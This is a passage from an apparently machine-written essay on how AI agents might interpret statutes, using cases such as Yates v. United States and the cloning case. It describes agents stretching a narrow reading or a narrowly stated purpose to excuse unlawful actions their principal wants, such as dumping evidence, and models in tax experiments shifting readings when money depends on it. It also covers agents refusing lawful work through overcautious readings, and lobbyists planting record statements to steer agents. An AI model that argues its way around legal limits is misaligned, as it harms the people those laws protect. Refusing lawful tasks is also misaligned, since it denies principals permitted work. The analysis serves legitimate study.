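| Cole | No ban | Flat ban | Ban with an ambulance exception |

Cole prefers a flat ban to a sensible ban with an exception because he expects people to hate the flat ban and demand its repeal. Ames and Cole both prefer the flat ban to the exception, Ames and Boyd prefer the exception to no ban, and Boyd and Cole prefer no ban to the flat ban. Whatever the council adopts, two of its three members prefer another option, so the order of voting decides the result. If the chair first puts the exception against no ban, the exception wins and then loses to the flat ban. If the chair first puts the flat ban against the exception, the flat ban wins and then loses to no ban.

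Suppose the chair used the order that produced the flat ban. The minutes record that the council rejected the ambulance exception by two votes to one. An intentionalist agent would naturally conclude that the council wanted ambulances kept out, but Boyd and Cole would both have let them in.

Defenders of legislative intent reply that a group can decide something without its members sharing a state of mind. The council rejected the exception by following its own rules for making decisions, whatever Cole was hoping for. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, accept that people identify the intention of a body with many members by looking at its procedure. But they also set out an argument by the Italian legal philosopher Francesca Poggi that limits this reply. She argues that legislators share an intention to take part in a procedure and to accept its result as law. That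 makes the approved text law, but it does not show that they agreed on what the text means. She also rejects hypothetical intentions, partly because an intention that nobody had cannot replace a speaker's real one. If she is right, appealing to procedure gives intentionalists only the enacted words, which textualists already had.

This seems too strict, because a procedure can settle more than the wording. *R-E-S-P-E-C-T* (Bell, 2000) quotes George Costello's argument that if Congress chooses to rely on committees to shape its bills, courts have little reason to deny the committees' importance. Members who rely on a committee's explanation when they vote have arguably adopted it. Bell also quotes Justice Scalia's answer: "We are governed by laws, not the intentions of legislators."

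Bell suggests holding legislatures to the justifications for their statutes that they gave the public in reports and speeches. An agent could do this even if Radin and Shepsle are right, since it would only have to find out what the legislature told people and would not have to claim that the record reveals a collective mind. This would move the agent some way towards purposivism, because a public justification usually states the law's aim.

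### Statutes that nobody wrote

In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an act that the city's 35-member council had adopted. He had typed a 49-word prompt and told none of his colleagues where the draft came from. Rabanos and Spaić use the episode to ask whether a text can be law if no one intended its content. They distinguish between intending to make law, intending to produce a text with this particular content, and intending to change how people behave. Rosário wanted to make a law and had a result in mind, but on their account nobody intended the particular words, so a reader cannot interpret the act by asking what its author meant by them.

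They conclude that law does not need an intending author. In their view, a text becomes law because a community treats it as law and it came about in the way the legal system requires. Its readers then give it its content. Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash disagree. They argue that marks on paper have no meaning without an author, since a reader cannot know from the marks alone what language they are in.

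For an agent, the practical difference may be smaller than the philosophical one. Legislators have always voted on words that other people wrote, as Radin complained, and they can adopt an explanation of a draft whether a person or a machine produced it. In the Porto Alegre case, the agent does lose the drafter's reason for choosing one word over another. Rosário's prompt would be good evidence of what he wanted, but his colleagues never saw it, so it is weak evidence of what the council decided.

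### When the reader is an AI agent

Researching legislative history used to be expensive because lawyers had to find and read thousands of pages for a sentence that might not help, and clients with less money could not afford the search. An agent can read a statute's full record in minutes. Easterbrook (1994), in *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation*, observes that people rarely bring clear cases to court. An agent regularly handles clear cases, so it could consult the record only for the few doubtful ones, at trivial expense. Reading quickly does not help where nobody kept a record, which is common for local bylaws.

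It could also reduce selective quotation. Scalia liked a colleague's comparison of legislative history to a crowded party where the judge looks over the other guests' heads for his friends. A developer can require the agent to list every passage on the disputed point, including those against its conclusion. The agent must still decide what the passages show about intent, and published tests of how well models do this are hard to find. The nearest work concerns ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' and people's answers to questions of legal interpretation, found a moderate correlation at best, and concluded that this was too weak for use in court. That study could check the models against what people said, but nobody can ask the Congress of 1885 about rectors, so a model that simulates its members may produce a fluent answer that no one can check.

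A more serious problem is that people can write the legislative record to influence how others will interpret the statute. Bell describes the textualists' charge that congressional staff, lobbyists and outvoted minorities put statements into legislative history to obtain what they could not get into the statute. He reports that critics doubt such distortion is widespread, and doubt that staff and lobbyists would lose influence if judges stopped reading the record. Bell himself objects that courts have no business correcting how Congress runs itself. This objection has less force against a developer, who is only deciding which evidence its agent should trust.

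AI agents would make it more rewarding to plant helpful statements in legislative history. Today, a lobbyist who gets a sentence into a committee report must wait for a lawsuit and hope that the judge believes it after hearing the other side. If thousands of agents consult the report before they act, the sentence influences their actions from the day the statute takes effect, with no opposing lawyer to point out where it came from. Language models also make it easy to produce many such statements, and members of Congress can add written remarks to the record that they never spoke aloud.

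A developer could tell the agent to ignore anything added after the vote and to give little weight to a claim that no other member had a chance to answer. An auditor could delete one passage from the record and run the agent again. If its answer changes from "allowed" to "forbidden", the permission depended on that passage, and someone should find out who added it. These checks would catch a clumsy insertion, but a careful lobbyist would persuade several members to make the same point in open debate, where it would look like evidence of what the legislature intended.

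## How would an agent read a statute by its purpose, and who controls the result?

A speech planted in the legislative record is less likely to mislead a purposivist agent than an intentionalist one, because a purposivist agent looks for the problem the statute was meant to address and does not need to know what any legislator had in mind. Committee reports and debates can help it identify that problem, but so can newspapers, accident records and the law before the statute.

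### Four questions from 1584

English judges set out a procedure for this in *Heydon's Case* (1584). A religious college in Devon had granted land to a father and son for their lives, and then leased the same land to a man named Heydon for eighty years. Under Henry VIII, Parliament dissolved the college and cancelled recent leases of any land in which somebody else already had an "estate or interest". The father and son held by copyhold, a humble kind of tenancy that rested on the custom of the manor, and the judges had to decide whether copyhold counted. They said that a court should ask four questions about a statute:

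1. What was the law before it?
2. What "mischief and defect" did that law fail to deal with?
3. What remedy did Parliament choose?
4. What was the true reason for the remedy?

The court should then choose the reading that suppresses the mischief and advances the remedy. Here the mischief was that religious houses, expecting the king to take their land, were tying it up in long leases. A lease on top of a copyhold tied up land just as effectively as any other lease, so the judges counted copyhold as an interest and Heydon lost his lease.

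An agent can answer the first three questions about the 1958 park ban from the council's records. The fourth is harder because the minutes support both safety and quiet as the ban's purpose, and the delivery robot's route depends on which one the agent picks.

### Presuming that legislators were reasonable

The best-known American version of purposive reading comes from *The Legal Process*, teaching materials that the Harvard professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks circulated in 1958. (Henry Hart is not the H. L. A. Hart who invented the park rule.) Hart and Sacks tell a court to decide what purpose it ought to attribute to a statute, and then read the words to carry out that purpose as well as it can. The court should presume that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the contrary is unmistakable.

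Hart and Sacks set two limits on reading a statute by its purpose. A court may not give the words a meaning they will not bear, and it may not override an established policy that legislatures must speak clearly on certain subjects. Crime is one such subject, so the words that separate an offence from lawful conduct must be especially clear.

This method avoids much of the trouble with legislative intent. The agent attributes a purpose to the statute and makes no claim about what the members were thinking, so it doesn't matter that one councillor was repaying a favour or that the order of voting decided the result. The drawback is that the phrase "ought to attribute" leaves a choice to the reader.

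The presumption can also be false. A state might make florists pass an exam because established florists wanted fewer competitors. An agent that presumes a respectable aim will probably conclude that the law is meant to keep consumers safe, and notice that selling flowers endangers nobody. Unless it takes seriously the limit on what the words can mean, it will then help an unlicensed seller open a stall, even though the law clearly forbids it.

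### One statute, three purposes

A reader can state even a genuine purpose narrowly or broadly, and the choice changes the answer. Section 1519 of the United States criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to destroy, conceal or falsify "any record, document, or tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress passed it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud and news came out that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been destroying documents.

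In this hypothetical, an agent keeps a fishing company's records and sends messages to its boats. Federal officers are investigating the company, and the owner wants to get rid of the evidence. The table shows what section 1519, taken alone, would forbid the agent to help with.

| Purpose of section 1519 | Shredding accounts that reveal a fraud | Deleting the log of an illegal catch | Throwing the illegal fish overboard |
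|---|---|---|---|
| Stop companies hiding financial fraud | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keep recorded information available to federal investigators | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Keep all physical evidence available to federal investigators | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Each of these purposes has some support in the record. All sides agree that Enron prompted the Act. The Senate committee's report calls the section "a new general anti shredding provision", which suggests a concern with records, but the same page says that it should "apply broadly to any acts to destroy or fabricate physical evidence".

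An agent could state the purpose even more broadly and say that Congress wanted to help federal officers find out the truth. On that view, a deckhand who refuses to answer their questions defeats the purpose. But keeping silent does not destroy or falsify any record or object, so the statute's words cannot cover it.

Section 1519 also applies to any matter within the jurisdiction of any federal department or agency, which would be strange wording for a law aimed only at financial fraud. An agent that requires a purpose to explain the whole provision can therefore reject that purpose, the narrowest of the three. It still has to choose between protecting records and protecting all evidence, and the Supreme Court split on that choice.

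### The captain who threw back the fish

In August 2007 an officer boarded John Yates's boat in the Gulf of Mexico and found 72 red grouper below the legal minimum of 20 inches. He told Yates to leave them in crates until the boat reached port. Yates had a crew member throw them into the sea and replace them with other fish. A jury convicted Yates under section 1519 and under a separate statute against destroying property to prevent its seizure.

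In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out the section 1519 conviction. Ginsburg, writing for four of the nine justices, read "tangible object" to cover only things used to record or preserve information, such as hard drives. A fish is plainly a tangible object in the ordinary sense, so this reading narrowed a prohibition whose words covered what Yates had done.

Ginsburg relied on the statute's text as well as its purpose. She pointed out that the section's heading mentions only records, and that another section of the same Act already forbade destroying any object to keep it out of an official proceeding. She also considered the neighbouring words, noting that nobody would describe a killer who wipes his fingerprints off a gun as "falsifying" the gun. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote with a similar argument. According to ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible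 object'?*, he thought making a false entry in something "makes no sense outside of file keeping".

Ginsburg appeals to purpose when she explains why the broad reading must be wrong. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS limits the “tangible objects” covered by 18 U.S.C. 1519* (2015) quotes her objection that it would cut the section "loose from its financial-fraud mooring". But her own reading also extends beyond financial fraud, because it covers a fisherman's logbook.

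Kagan (2015), dissenting for four justices in *Yates v. United States*, said the purpose of section 1519 was to punish people who destroy "any physical evidence" to thwart federal law enforcement. She noted that the drafters had called Enron "only a case study". Earlier law made it a crime to induce someone else to destroy records, documents or other objects, but not to destroy them oneself, and Congress wrote section 1519 to close that gap. Exempting fish would leave part of the gap open. She saw no policy reason to treat a man who dumps undersized fish more leniently than one who shreds the log of the same catch.

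Kagan's statement of the purpose seems to fit the text better. Both opinions drew on wording as well as aims, and Scalia joined her dissent, so the case does not divide purposivists from textualists. Kagan thought section 1519 a bad law, too broad and with too high a maximum penalty, and suspected that this was the real issue in the case. A judge who agrees can spare a fisherman a felony conviction by reading the section narrowly, but an agent that reads it narrowly beforehand only helps to destroy the evidence. The same difference affects the rule of lenity, which the Court was ready to apply if any doubt remained, according to Justia's *Yates v. United States* (2015).

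The justices had to decide whether Yates had violated section 1519, but an agent has to decide whether it may send the message telling the crew to dump the fish. The answer was no on every justice's view, because Yates never contested his conviction under the statute on preventing seizure. An agent that took its narrow reading of section 1519 as permission to send the message would still have broken the law.

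### The embryo that nobody had fertilised

Purpose can also extend a prohibition to conduct that its words barely reach. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1990 fertilisation was the only known way to create one. Scientists later developed cell nuclear replacement, which produces a cloned embryo without fertilisation by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from another cell.

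The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed research on embryos, went to court to argue that the Act therefore did not apply to cloned embryos. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, a win for the Alliance would have left cloning for any purpose other than reproduction effectively unregulated. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Alliance in January 2002, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. It said it would adopt a "strained" reading of a statute if the reading was viable without stretching the language to breaking point and was plainly necessary to give effect to Parliament's intention.

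The House of Lords, then the highest court, reached the same result in March 2003. In *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham described the court's task as giving effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". He reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body. In his reading, the words about fertilisation marked when the Act began to apply to an embryo, and Parliament had not meant them to distinguish embryos by how they were made.

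Bingham also explained that a court cannot apply an old law about dogs to cats, though it can apply it to an animal that people did not regard as a dog when Parliament passed the law but do now. *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* notes that the Lords adopted an earlier judgment, from a 1981 case about nurses and abortion, in which Lord Wilberforce told courts not to fill gaps by asking what Parliament would have done about a case it never considered. Judges using Posner's imaginative reconstruction ask that very question. A purposivist agent following Wilberforce would ask whether a delivery robot is the same kind of thing as the vehicles the council banned in 1958, given the ban's purpose, rather than what that council would have done about robots.

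The Lords refused a second extension in the same case. The Act forbade the licensing authority to permit replacing the nucleus of a cell "of an embryo", and the Alliance argued as a fallback that this banned cell nuclear replacement outright. The Lords disagreed because the procedure replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. The judges cited Parliament's purpose both for extending the definition of an embryo and for reading this provision literally.

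### Refusing too much and excusing too much

An agent that mistakenly extends a prohibition will wrongly refuse a task, but if it mistakenly narrows one, it will do something illegal and believe that it was justified.

The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on the statute. In 2000, a laboratory's agent that applied the 1990 Act to cloned embryos would have told the scientists to get a licence first. If the agent had been wrong, they would have lost some months. When an agent wrongly extends a flat ban, its principal cannot go ahead at all, because no licence is available.

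It is harder to notice when an agent reads a statute too narrowly. The owner of the fishing company will complain if the agent refuses a lawful order, but he has no reason to complain when it sends an unlawful message he asked for, and the agent's log will justify the message with a sensible-looking paragraph about Enron. A developer who adjusts the agent mainly in response to customers' complaints will hear about excessive refusals but little about the unlawful actions the agent excused, so the agent will drift towards narrow readings. To correct for this, somebody also has to review the requests the agent allowed.

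### What the method is good for

Purposive reading deals well with circumstances that drafters did not foresee. *Purposive Interpretation and the March of Genetic Technology* (2003), a comment on the cloning case, quotes an Australian court's description of law as marching with medicine "but in the rear and limping a little". When an agent applies a statute to a new technology before the legislature has amended it, the words may fit badly, but the statute's aim is often still clear.

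Reading a statute by its purpose is also the natural defence against loopholes. The judges in *Heydon's Case* told courts to suppress "subtle inventions and evasions" that would keep the mischief going. A purposivist agent given the tax straddle from the earlier experiment would ask why Congress had limited straddles. It would find that taxpayers had been claiming losses they had not really suffered, and see that the plan produced such a loss. It could then refuse to help with the plan without finding a general anti-avoidance rule elsewhere in the code.

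The defence only works if the agent reasons honestly about the statute's purpose. An agent that wants its principal to win can also use purpose to avoid clear words, for example by saying that the park ban was about speed and that a van at walking pace does no harm. By describing the purpose narrowly, it can create a gap that a textualist agent would have to find in the wording. A developer could allow the agent to use purpose only to add prohibitions, never to remove them, but that agent would keep the ambulance out of the park.

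Legislatures also deliberately limit how far they pursue a purpose. The Supreme Court said in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987) that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". A speed limit of 30 miles an hour exists to save lives, and a limit of 20 would save more, but an agent that refused to let a van travel at 29 would ignore the balance the legislature struck. The more generally an agent states a purpose, the easier this mistake becomes, because a goal such as "safety" does not specify how far to pursue it.

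### Whose purpose is it?

If the record leaves several purposes open, the reader has to choose between them on some other basis. A human judge relies on their own sense of what is reasonable, and an AI agent is likely to rely on the sense of what is reasonable that it acquired in training.

Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) examines this through the work of the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An ordinary purposivist asks what aim a single statute serves. Dworkin's judge goes further and asks which reading makes the community's law as a whole morally best.

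The judge begins by listing principles that might decide the case. She drops those that don't fit most of the important precedents and those that state no principle of justice. She then tests the remaining principles for "fit" by checking them against the rest of the law. Of those that pass, she picks the one that shows the law in its "best light", judged by political morality, which combines her own view of justice with her community's views. Where the two conflict, she has to decide which matters more.

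Caputo matches these steps to how developers build language models. Fit corresponds to pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. The best-light test corresponds to finetuning, in which the developer trains the model to prefer answers that agree with chosen principles. He admits the match is imperfect, because Dworkin's judge applies moral tests at the fit stage and a model in pretraining does not. For an agent, it also matters that the judge fits her reading to statutes and cases, while a pretrained model is fitted to whatever people wrote, including much that is wrong about the law.

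The comparison helps show who controls the result. According to Caputo, AI companies write the principles that they train into their models. If those principles serve as the best-light test, the company's values determine the outcome in cases that text and precedent leave open, such as whether section 1519 protects only records or all evidence. This can happen even if no one at the company has considered whether the statute covers fish.

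Vague principles make the influence harder to see. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced a detailed list of principles with a single one, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at spotting harmful answers than one trained on people's ratings. But the researchers warned that this approach leaves the AI system to decide what "good for humanity" means, and that the system's interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. An instruction to "follow the purpose of the law" would have the same weakness. The developer might not have chosen, or even know, the purposes the agent attributes to a statute.

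Judges run a similar risk. Caputo reports law professor Cass Sunstein's argument that very general principles let a judge reach whatever result he likes. Sunstein's example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare without testing that principle against other cases.

### Would better reasoning help?

Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day draw on purposivism and on theories like Dworkin's, which appeal to general principles such as justice and fairness. They say AI systems cannot yet do the reasoning this requires, but they expect improvement. Claims about what AI cannot yet do go out of date quickly, and this one covers two different abilities.

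To read a statute by its purpose, an agent must recognise what the rule is for. The card game that Choi and colleagues used suggests that agents can sometimes do this with simple rules. But that game and the work of Liu and colleagues also showed that an agent may fail to see that its plan defeats a rule's purpose, or see it and go ahead anyway.

The other ability is choosing well between purposes that the law leaves open. It is less clear whether better reasoning would settle that choice, or what a test of this ability would measure. In *Yates*, nine experienced justices read the same Senate report and disagreed about the purpose of section 1519. If two capable agents disagreed in the same way, a developer could not tell from their reasoning alone which was mistaken.

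Caputo proposes using examples to make the principles more definite. A model would generate many cases that test a principle, members of the public would discuss and decide them, and their decisions would become fixed points for the agent to reason from. He also wants higher-ranking principles that say what to do when values conflict, including protection for minorities. In a partial precedent, Anthropic collected suggestions from about a thousand people and reduced them to 75 principles, roughly half of which overlapped with the company's own list. Caputo objects that this exercise adopted what most participants wanted and left out the minority's views.

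For the park, a panel of residents could decide whether the rule covers robots, ambulances, ice-cream vans and mobility scooters, and the agent could use their answers to judge other cases. This would take some of the choice away from the developer. It would also record what people today think the rule is for, which may not be what the council was trying to achieve in 1958.

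## Which theory fits law as a hard limit, and which fits law as evidence of values?

An agent that treats the ban on vehicles as a hard limit has to find out what the council of 1958 forbade, because the council had the power to ban things whether or not anybody agreed with it. A panel of residents has no such power, though it can tell the agent what people want from their park today. If the agent instead treats the ban as evidence of what people care about, it may learn as much from the panel, the minutes and the park keeper as from the sign at the gate.

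### Why make law the limit?

A developer who wants an agent to refuse some of its principal's orders must give it grounds for refusal. AI safety researchers have proposed moral principles that the principal cannot override, an approach they call value-alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues offer law as an alternative and claim four advantages for it. Democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles from outside the law. Lawyers broadly agree on where to find the law (in constitutions, statutes and decided cases), but no written list of moral principles is accepted in the same way. Legal prohibitions usually state what they require more clearly than moral ones do, even though legislatures often draft badly. Finally, courts can settle disputes about what a law means.

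Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, adds some evidence that lawyers agree with one another, noting that appeal judges in the American federal courts uphold more than 90% of trial courts' decisions. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeal judges defer to trial judges on many questions, but no school of ethics could show anything similar.

Whether an agent keeps these advantages of law over ethics depends on how it reads statutes. A legislature's legitimacy attaches to what it enacted, so an agent that attributes a purpose to a statute and acts on it has supplied part of the rule itself. The list of agreed sources doesn't mention council minutes or committee reports, so an intentionalist agent relies on material whose authority lawyers dispute. A purpose such as "safety" is about as vague as the moral principles the developer wanted to avoid.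 The courts' power to settle disputes helps every theory equally, since the agent must follow a binding decision however the judges reached it. But that power is little help to an agent that has to act before any court has interpreted the statute.

### What a limit has to do

An agent consults a hard limit when somebody wants to cross it. Usually that is the principal, who wants something done, but it may be the agent itself, if it has concluded that breaking a law would do more good than harm. If a good enough argument can override the limit at that moment, the limit is only one more thing to weigh. People also have to plan around the limit, and because developers can't supervise every agent, somebody must be able to check later whether the agent kept to it. A theory of interpretation for law as a hard limit should therefore give answers that people can know in advance, that an auditor can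 check, and that the agent cannot argue away.

How well people can know a limit in advance depends at least as much on the law as on the theory used to read it. Anyone can apply a duty to report cash transactions above $10,000. But *Law-Following AI* also proposes that agents obey basic tort law, much of which demands "reasonable" care, and the ordinary meaning of that word settles very little. Boeglin cites a 1932 decision in which a court found it unreasonable to run a tugboat without a radio, although fitting one was not a widespread practice. An agent managing tugboats that year could not have learned this from a dictionary. When a law sets this kind of standard, textualism gives an agent no special advantage, because the agent has to study past cases like everyone else.

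Textualism does better than its rivals where the legislature used definite words. A visitor can read the bylaw at the park gate but will not have the minutes, so an intentionalist agent may refuse things for reasons the visitor could not have discovered. A purposivist agent is fairly predictable in central cases, because everybody knows roughly why parks keep cars out, but it becomes unpredictable in the cases people would most want to ask about, such as the delivery robot.

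An auditor would also find the textualist agent easiest to check. With an intentionalist agent, the auditor can confirm that it quoted the record fairly but then has to redo the historical argument. With a purposivist agent, the auditor can reject a purpose that fails to explain the whole provision, as the fraud-only reading of section 1519 did. But if two purposes pass that test, the auditor has no good basis for marking either wrong.

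An agent can argue its way out of a limit under any of the theories. In the tax experiments, models changed how they read a sentence when money depended on it, and an agent could as easily pick out a helpful speech or describe a purpose narrowly. But the wording at least stays the same from one request to the next, while a purposivist agent writes a new statement of the purpose each time, after seeing the principal's order. A developer could reduce this danger by having someone record the purpose of each important statute before any orders arrive, but the agent would then have to interpret that statement too.

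Textualism does best on these tests, though mostly where a statute's wording is definite. The tests do not measure whether a legal limit still protects people after an agent finds a gap in it.

### Could programmers fix the limit in code?

One might hope to get rid of interpretation by writing the limit as code, which would leave the agent nothing to argue about. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tried this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. Their system, the Legislated Planner, chooses each move in four steps:

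1. It proposes a number of possible pushes.
2. A learned model of the world predicts where each push would leave the cube.
3. A program works out whether the coded laws forbid that result.
4. The planner deletes the illegal pushes and chooses among the rest.

The basic law forbids the cube to enter the centre cell unless it first checks in at a yellow cell without having broken the law. A sign then turns green and the centre opens. *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), Cognizant AI Lab's account of its own work, gives this kind of context as the reason for using law at all. An ordinary safety barrier stays where it is, whereas under the law the same push may be illegal at one moment and legal at the next. The agent coped with this fairly well. When the law closed the centre, the agent moved the cube in on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% once the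 sign turned green.

Even a ban on one cell of a grid needs interpretation, because somebody has to decide when a cube is "in" the cell. It might be enough for a corner to cross the line, or the cube's centre might have to cross. The ban might apply along the cube's whole path or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under all four combinations. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the ban.

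| What must stay out of the cell | Along the whole path | Only where the cube rests |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of the cube | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Every part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The robot did exactly the same things in every case. The researchers used the strictest of the four measures for their main results, but they looked only at the cube's centre when scoring whether it had reached its goal. They call this pair of choices an "ad hoc engineering judgment" and say they discovered how many measures were possible only by building the system, which a legislator drafting the rule would never do.

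A cube partly inside a closed cell raises a problem that lawyers would recognise from vans that stop with two wheels on the road and two on the grass. A textualist would ask whether people would ordinarily say that the cube was in the cell. A purposivist would ask why the law closes the cell. A brief crossing does no harm if the aim is to stop cubes piling up, but not even a corner may cross if the aim is to protect something fragile there. The researchers invented this law for their experiment, so it had no such aim. An engineer coding a real statute would often have better guidance about its aim, but would still have to choose a reading, and that choice would apply to every robot that runs the code.

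Waldner and colleagues propose including with each rule the practical definition its drafters used. This would return the choice to the legislature, or at least let an auditor see where the engineer departed from that definition. Their system already logs the rule applied, the facts and the verdict. An auditor can use the log to check whether the agent followed the code, but not whether the code was a fair reading of the law.

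Writing the law as code did not help the agent get its facts right either. An agent that received the cube's true position from the simulator obeyed the law in 93% of runs, compared with 64.7% for an agent that had to predict the position from camera images. Another coded rule told the agent to move the cube out of the centre if it was there illegally. That rule took effect 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, so the agent was correcting a violation it had not committed.

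### Should an agent obey rules that nobody enforces?

Code applies a rule every time, and so does an agent that never forgets one. Legislatures have mostly written rules for people, who constantly break minor ones and are seldom punished. Automatic enforcement can therefore make a law harsher than lawmakers meant. As an example, O'Keefe and colleagues cite research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Officials now enforce it selectively, but software could enforce it across the whole internet.

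Suppose the park bylaw also bans ball games, but successive keepers have let toddlers kick balls about for sixty years. A parent asks an agent to plan a birthday party there with a football match. A textualist agent refuses to plan the match, because disuse does not repeal a law. An intentionalist agent might suspect that the council relied on the keeper to be lenient, but the minutes are unlikely to confirm it, since legislators rarely say they expect people to ignore a rule. A purposivist agent concludes that the ban is meant to protect windows and elderly walkers, and plans the match. This result is sensible, but the agent has excused a violation because it looks harmless, which a hard limit is supposed to prevent.

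Like O'Keefe and colleagues, Boeglin does not ask for perfect obedience. An agent can be "rule-guided" without being "rule-governed", a phrase he borrows from Henry Prakken, who writes on AI and law. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, so Boeglin suggests that an agent focus on those that carry meaningful sanctions and that officials regularly enforce.

Some selection of which laws to treat as hard limits seems unavoidable, but selecting by penalties and enforcement is what a henchman would do. Officials may neglect a law because it no longer matters, or because the people it protects, such as underpaid farm workers, cannot get anyone to listen. An agent using Boeglin's test would treat both kinds of law alike. *Law-Following AI* instead selects by subject, putting the central parts of criminal and constitutional law ahead of niche areas. This seems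 better because somebody can draw up the list before any principal gives an order, and a legislature can revise it. The agent can still use the remaining laws as evidence. It could tell the parent about the ban on ball games, mention that the keeper doesn't seem to mind, and let the parent decide.

Even a limit on the most serious matters can do harm if the agent applies it too cautiously. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it.

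### Law as a coach

One argument for using law as evidence of people's values is that better evidence has been hard to find. Surveys are one alternative. Boeglin describes the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people how self-driving cars should behave in moral dilemmas. Most preferred to save more lives, but the answers were noisy and varied between cultures. People in poorer countries also tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people, a preference few developers would want to train into a car.

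John Nay proposed in *Law Informs Code* (2023) that AI systems should learn from law. In a passage Boeglin quotes, Nay argues that democracy already has a widely accepted way to draw out people's values, combine them and update the result as opinion changes. That process produces statutes and court decisions. Boeglin adds that these texts suit machine learning because they supply general principles and a huge number of worked examples of how to apply them.

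Boeglin thinks that earlier writers treated law mainly as an umpire, which calls a foul when an AI system misbehaves. He wants law to serve as a coach as well, a source of solutions that the system can copy. He distinguishes learning from the law from obeying it. Nobody can prosecute an AI system, but it can still learn from criminal law what people condemn. American law does not treat an AI system as a legal agent that owes its user loyalty, but the system can still learn from agency law that it should not book you a worse hotel because the hotel pays its developer a higher commission.

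Much of this coaching comes from the law of agency and contract, which judges built largely through cases, so theories of statutory interpretation matter less there. They matter when Boeglin asks what statutes show about a society's ethics. He suggests that an AI system might conclude from laws on public spending and benefits that society generally puts people who cannot work ahead of people who do not want to, and that it values children's education above adults' and local sports teams above graffiti collectives.

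A subsidy for a sports team may show that voters love the team, or that its owners hired good lobbyists. A purposivist who follows Hart and Sacks presumes that reasonable legislators had a reasonable aim, and so will tend to favor the first explanation. That presumption makes some sense when an agent has to obey the statute anyway, but it does harm when the agent is gathering evidence of values, because it makes every statute look like the expression of a respectable public value. An agent that wants to learn from a law should be more suspicious, and should ask who wanted the law and who gained from it.

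### Cases outside the statute

A statute treated as a constraint restricts only conduct within its scope, but as evidence of values it can also inform judgments about conduct outside that scope. Boeglin's example is the American law against producing sexual material that depicts people under eighteen. He relies on a distinction, rooted in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's work, between rules that guide the public's conduct and rules that tell officials how to decide cases. Courts need an exact age, but the lesson for the public is that it is wrong to make such material depicting young people. An AI system might therefore conclude that making material that depicts somebody who turned eighteen yesterday is unethical, even though the law allows it.

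The same reasoning works for the statute in *Bostock*. Title VII applies only to employers with at least fifteen employees. Suppose the owner of a firm with twelve, in a state with no such law of its own, tells a recruiting agent to drop every applicant of a certain religion. Title VII does not forbid this, so an agent that used it only as a constraint would go ahead. As evidence of values, the statute still counts heavily against the order, because Congress most plausibly exempted small firms to spare them the cost of paperwork and lawsuits, not because it approved of their discriminating. The agent can weigh that evidence with whatever else its developer has told it to consider, and it can at least tell the owner why it objects.

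Before an agent treats the absence of a law as a sign of public approval, it should check that the legislature was free to pass one. Hate speech, for example, is generally legal in the United States, but the Constitution stops legislatures from passing many laws against speech, so the absence of a ban shows little about what people think of hate speech.

A law can also be good evidence of values that nobody should copy. Boeglin notes that some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex, and he worries about AI systems absorbing those values. An agent that treats law as evidence can give such a law little weight. This is an advantage over treating law as a hard limit, but it also lets the agent's developer decide which laws deserve weight.

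### Does text go with limits and purpose with evidence?

A rule that agents read statutes by their words when obeying them and by their purpose when learning from them would fail in several places. The rule would be convenient, since textualism did best on the tests for a limit and a statute's purpose sounds like a statement of values.

An agent can obey every word of a limit and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a law forbids any employer to keep a driver at the wheel for more than eleven hours a day. A haulage company owns two subsidiaries, and its agent schedules the same driver for ten hours a day with each. Unless the statute covers related companies, a textualist agent may well find this lawful. People could know the limit in advance and an auditor could confirm that the agent kept to it, but an exhausted driver would still be on the road. A purposivist agent would refuse the schedule,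 so purpose has some place in reading a hard limit.

However, a statute's wording may be better evidence of values than its purpose. In *Statutes' Domains* (1983), Frank Easterbrook argued that statutes often record compromises that no single purpose captures. Boeglin cites a related argument by Cass Sunstein, that people who disagree about principles can often still agree on a particular outcome and write it into law. For example, an agent that summarizes Title VII as "end discrimination at work" leaves out the exemption for small firms. The fifteen-employee threshold is better evidence than that summary of how much burden Congress was willing to put on employers for the sake of equality. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an agent should handle rules that divide gains between consumers and corporations. An agent that describes such a rule as "consumer protection" overstates what the legislature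 gave consumers.

Wording also has limits as evidence. An agent cannot tell from the number fifteen alone why Congress chose it, and has to read the debates to find out.

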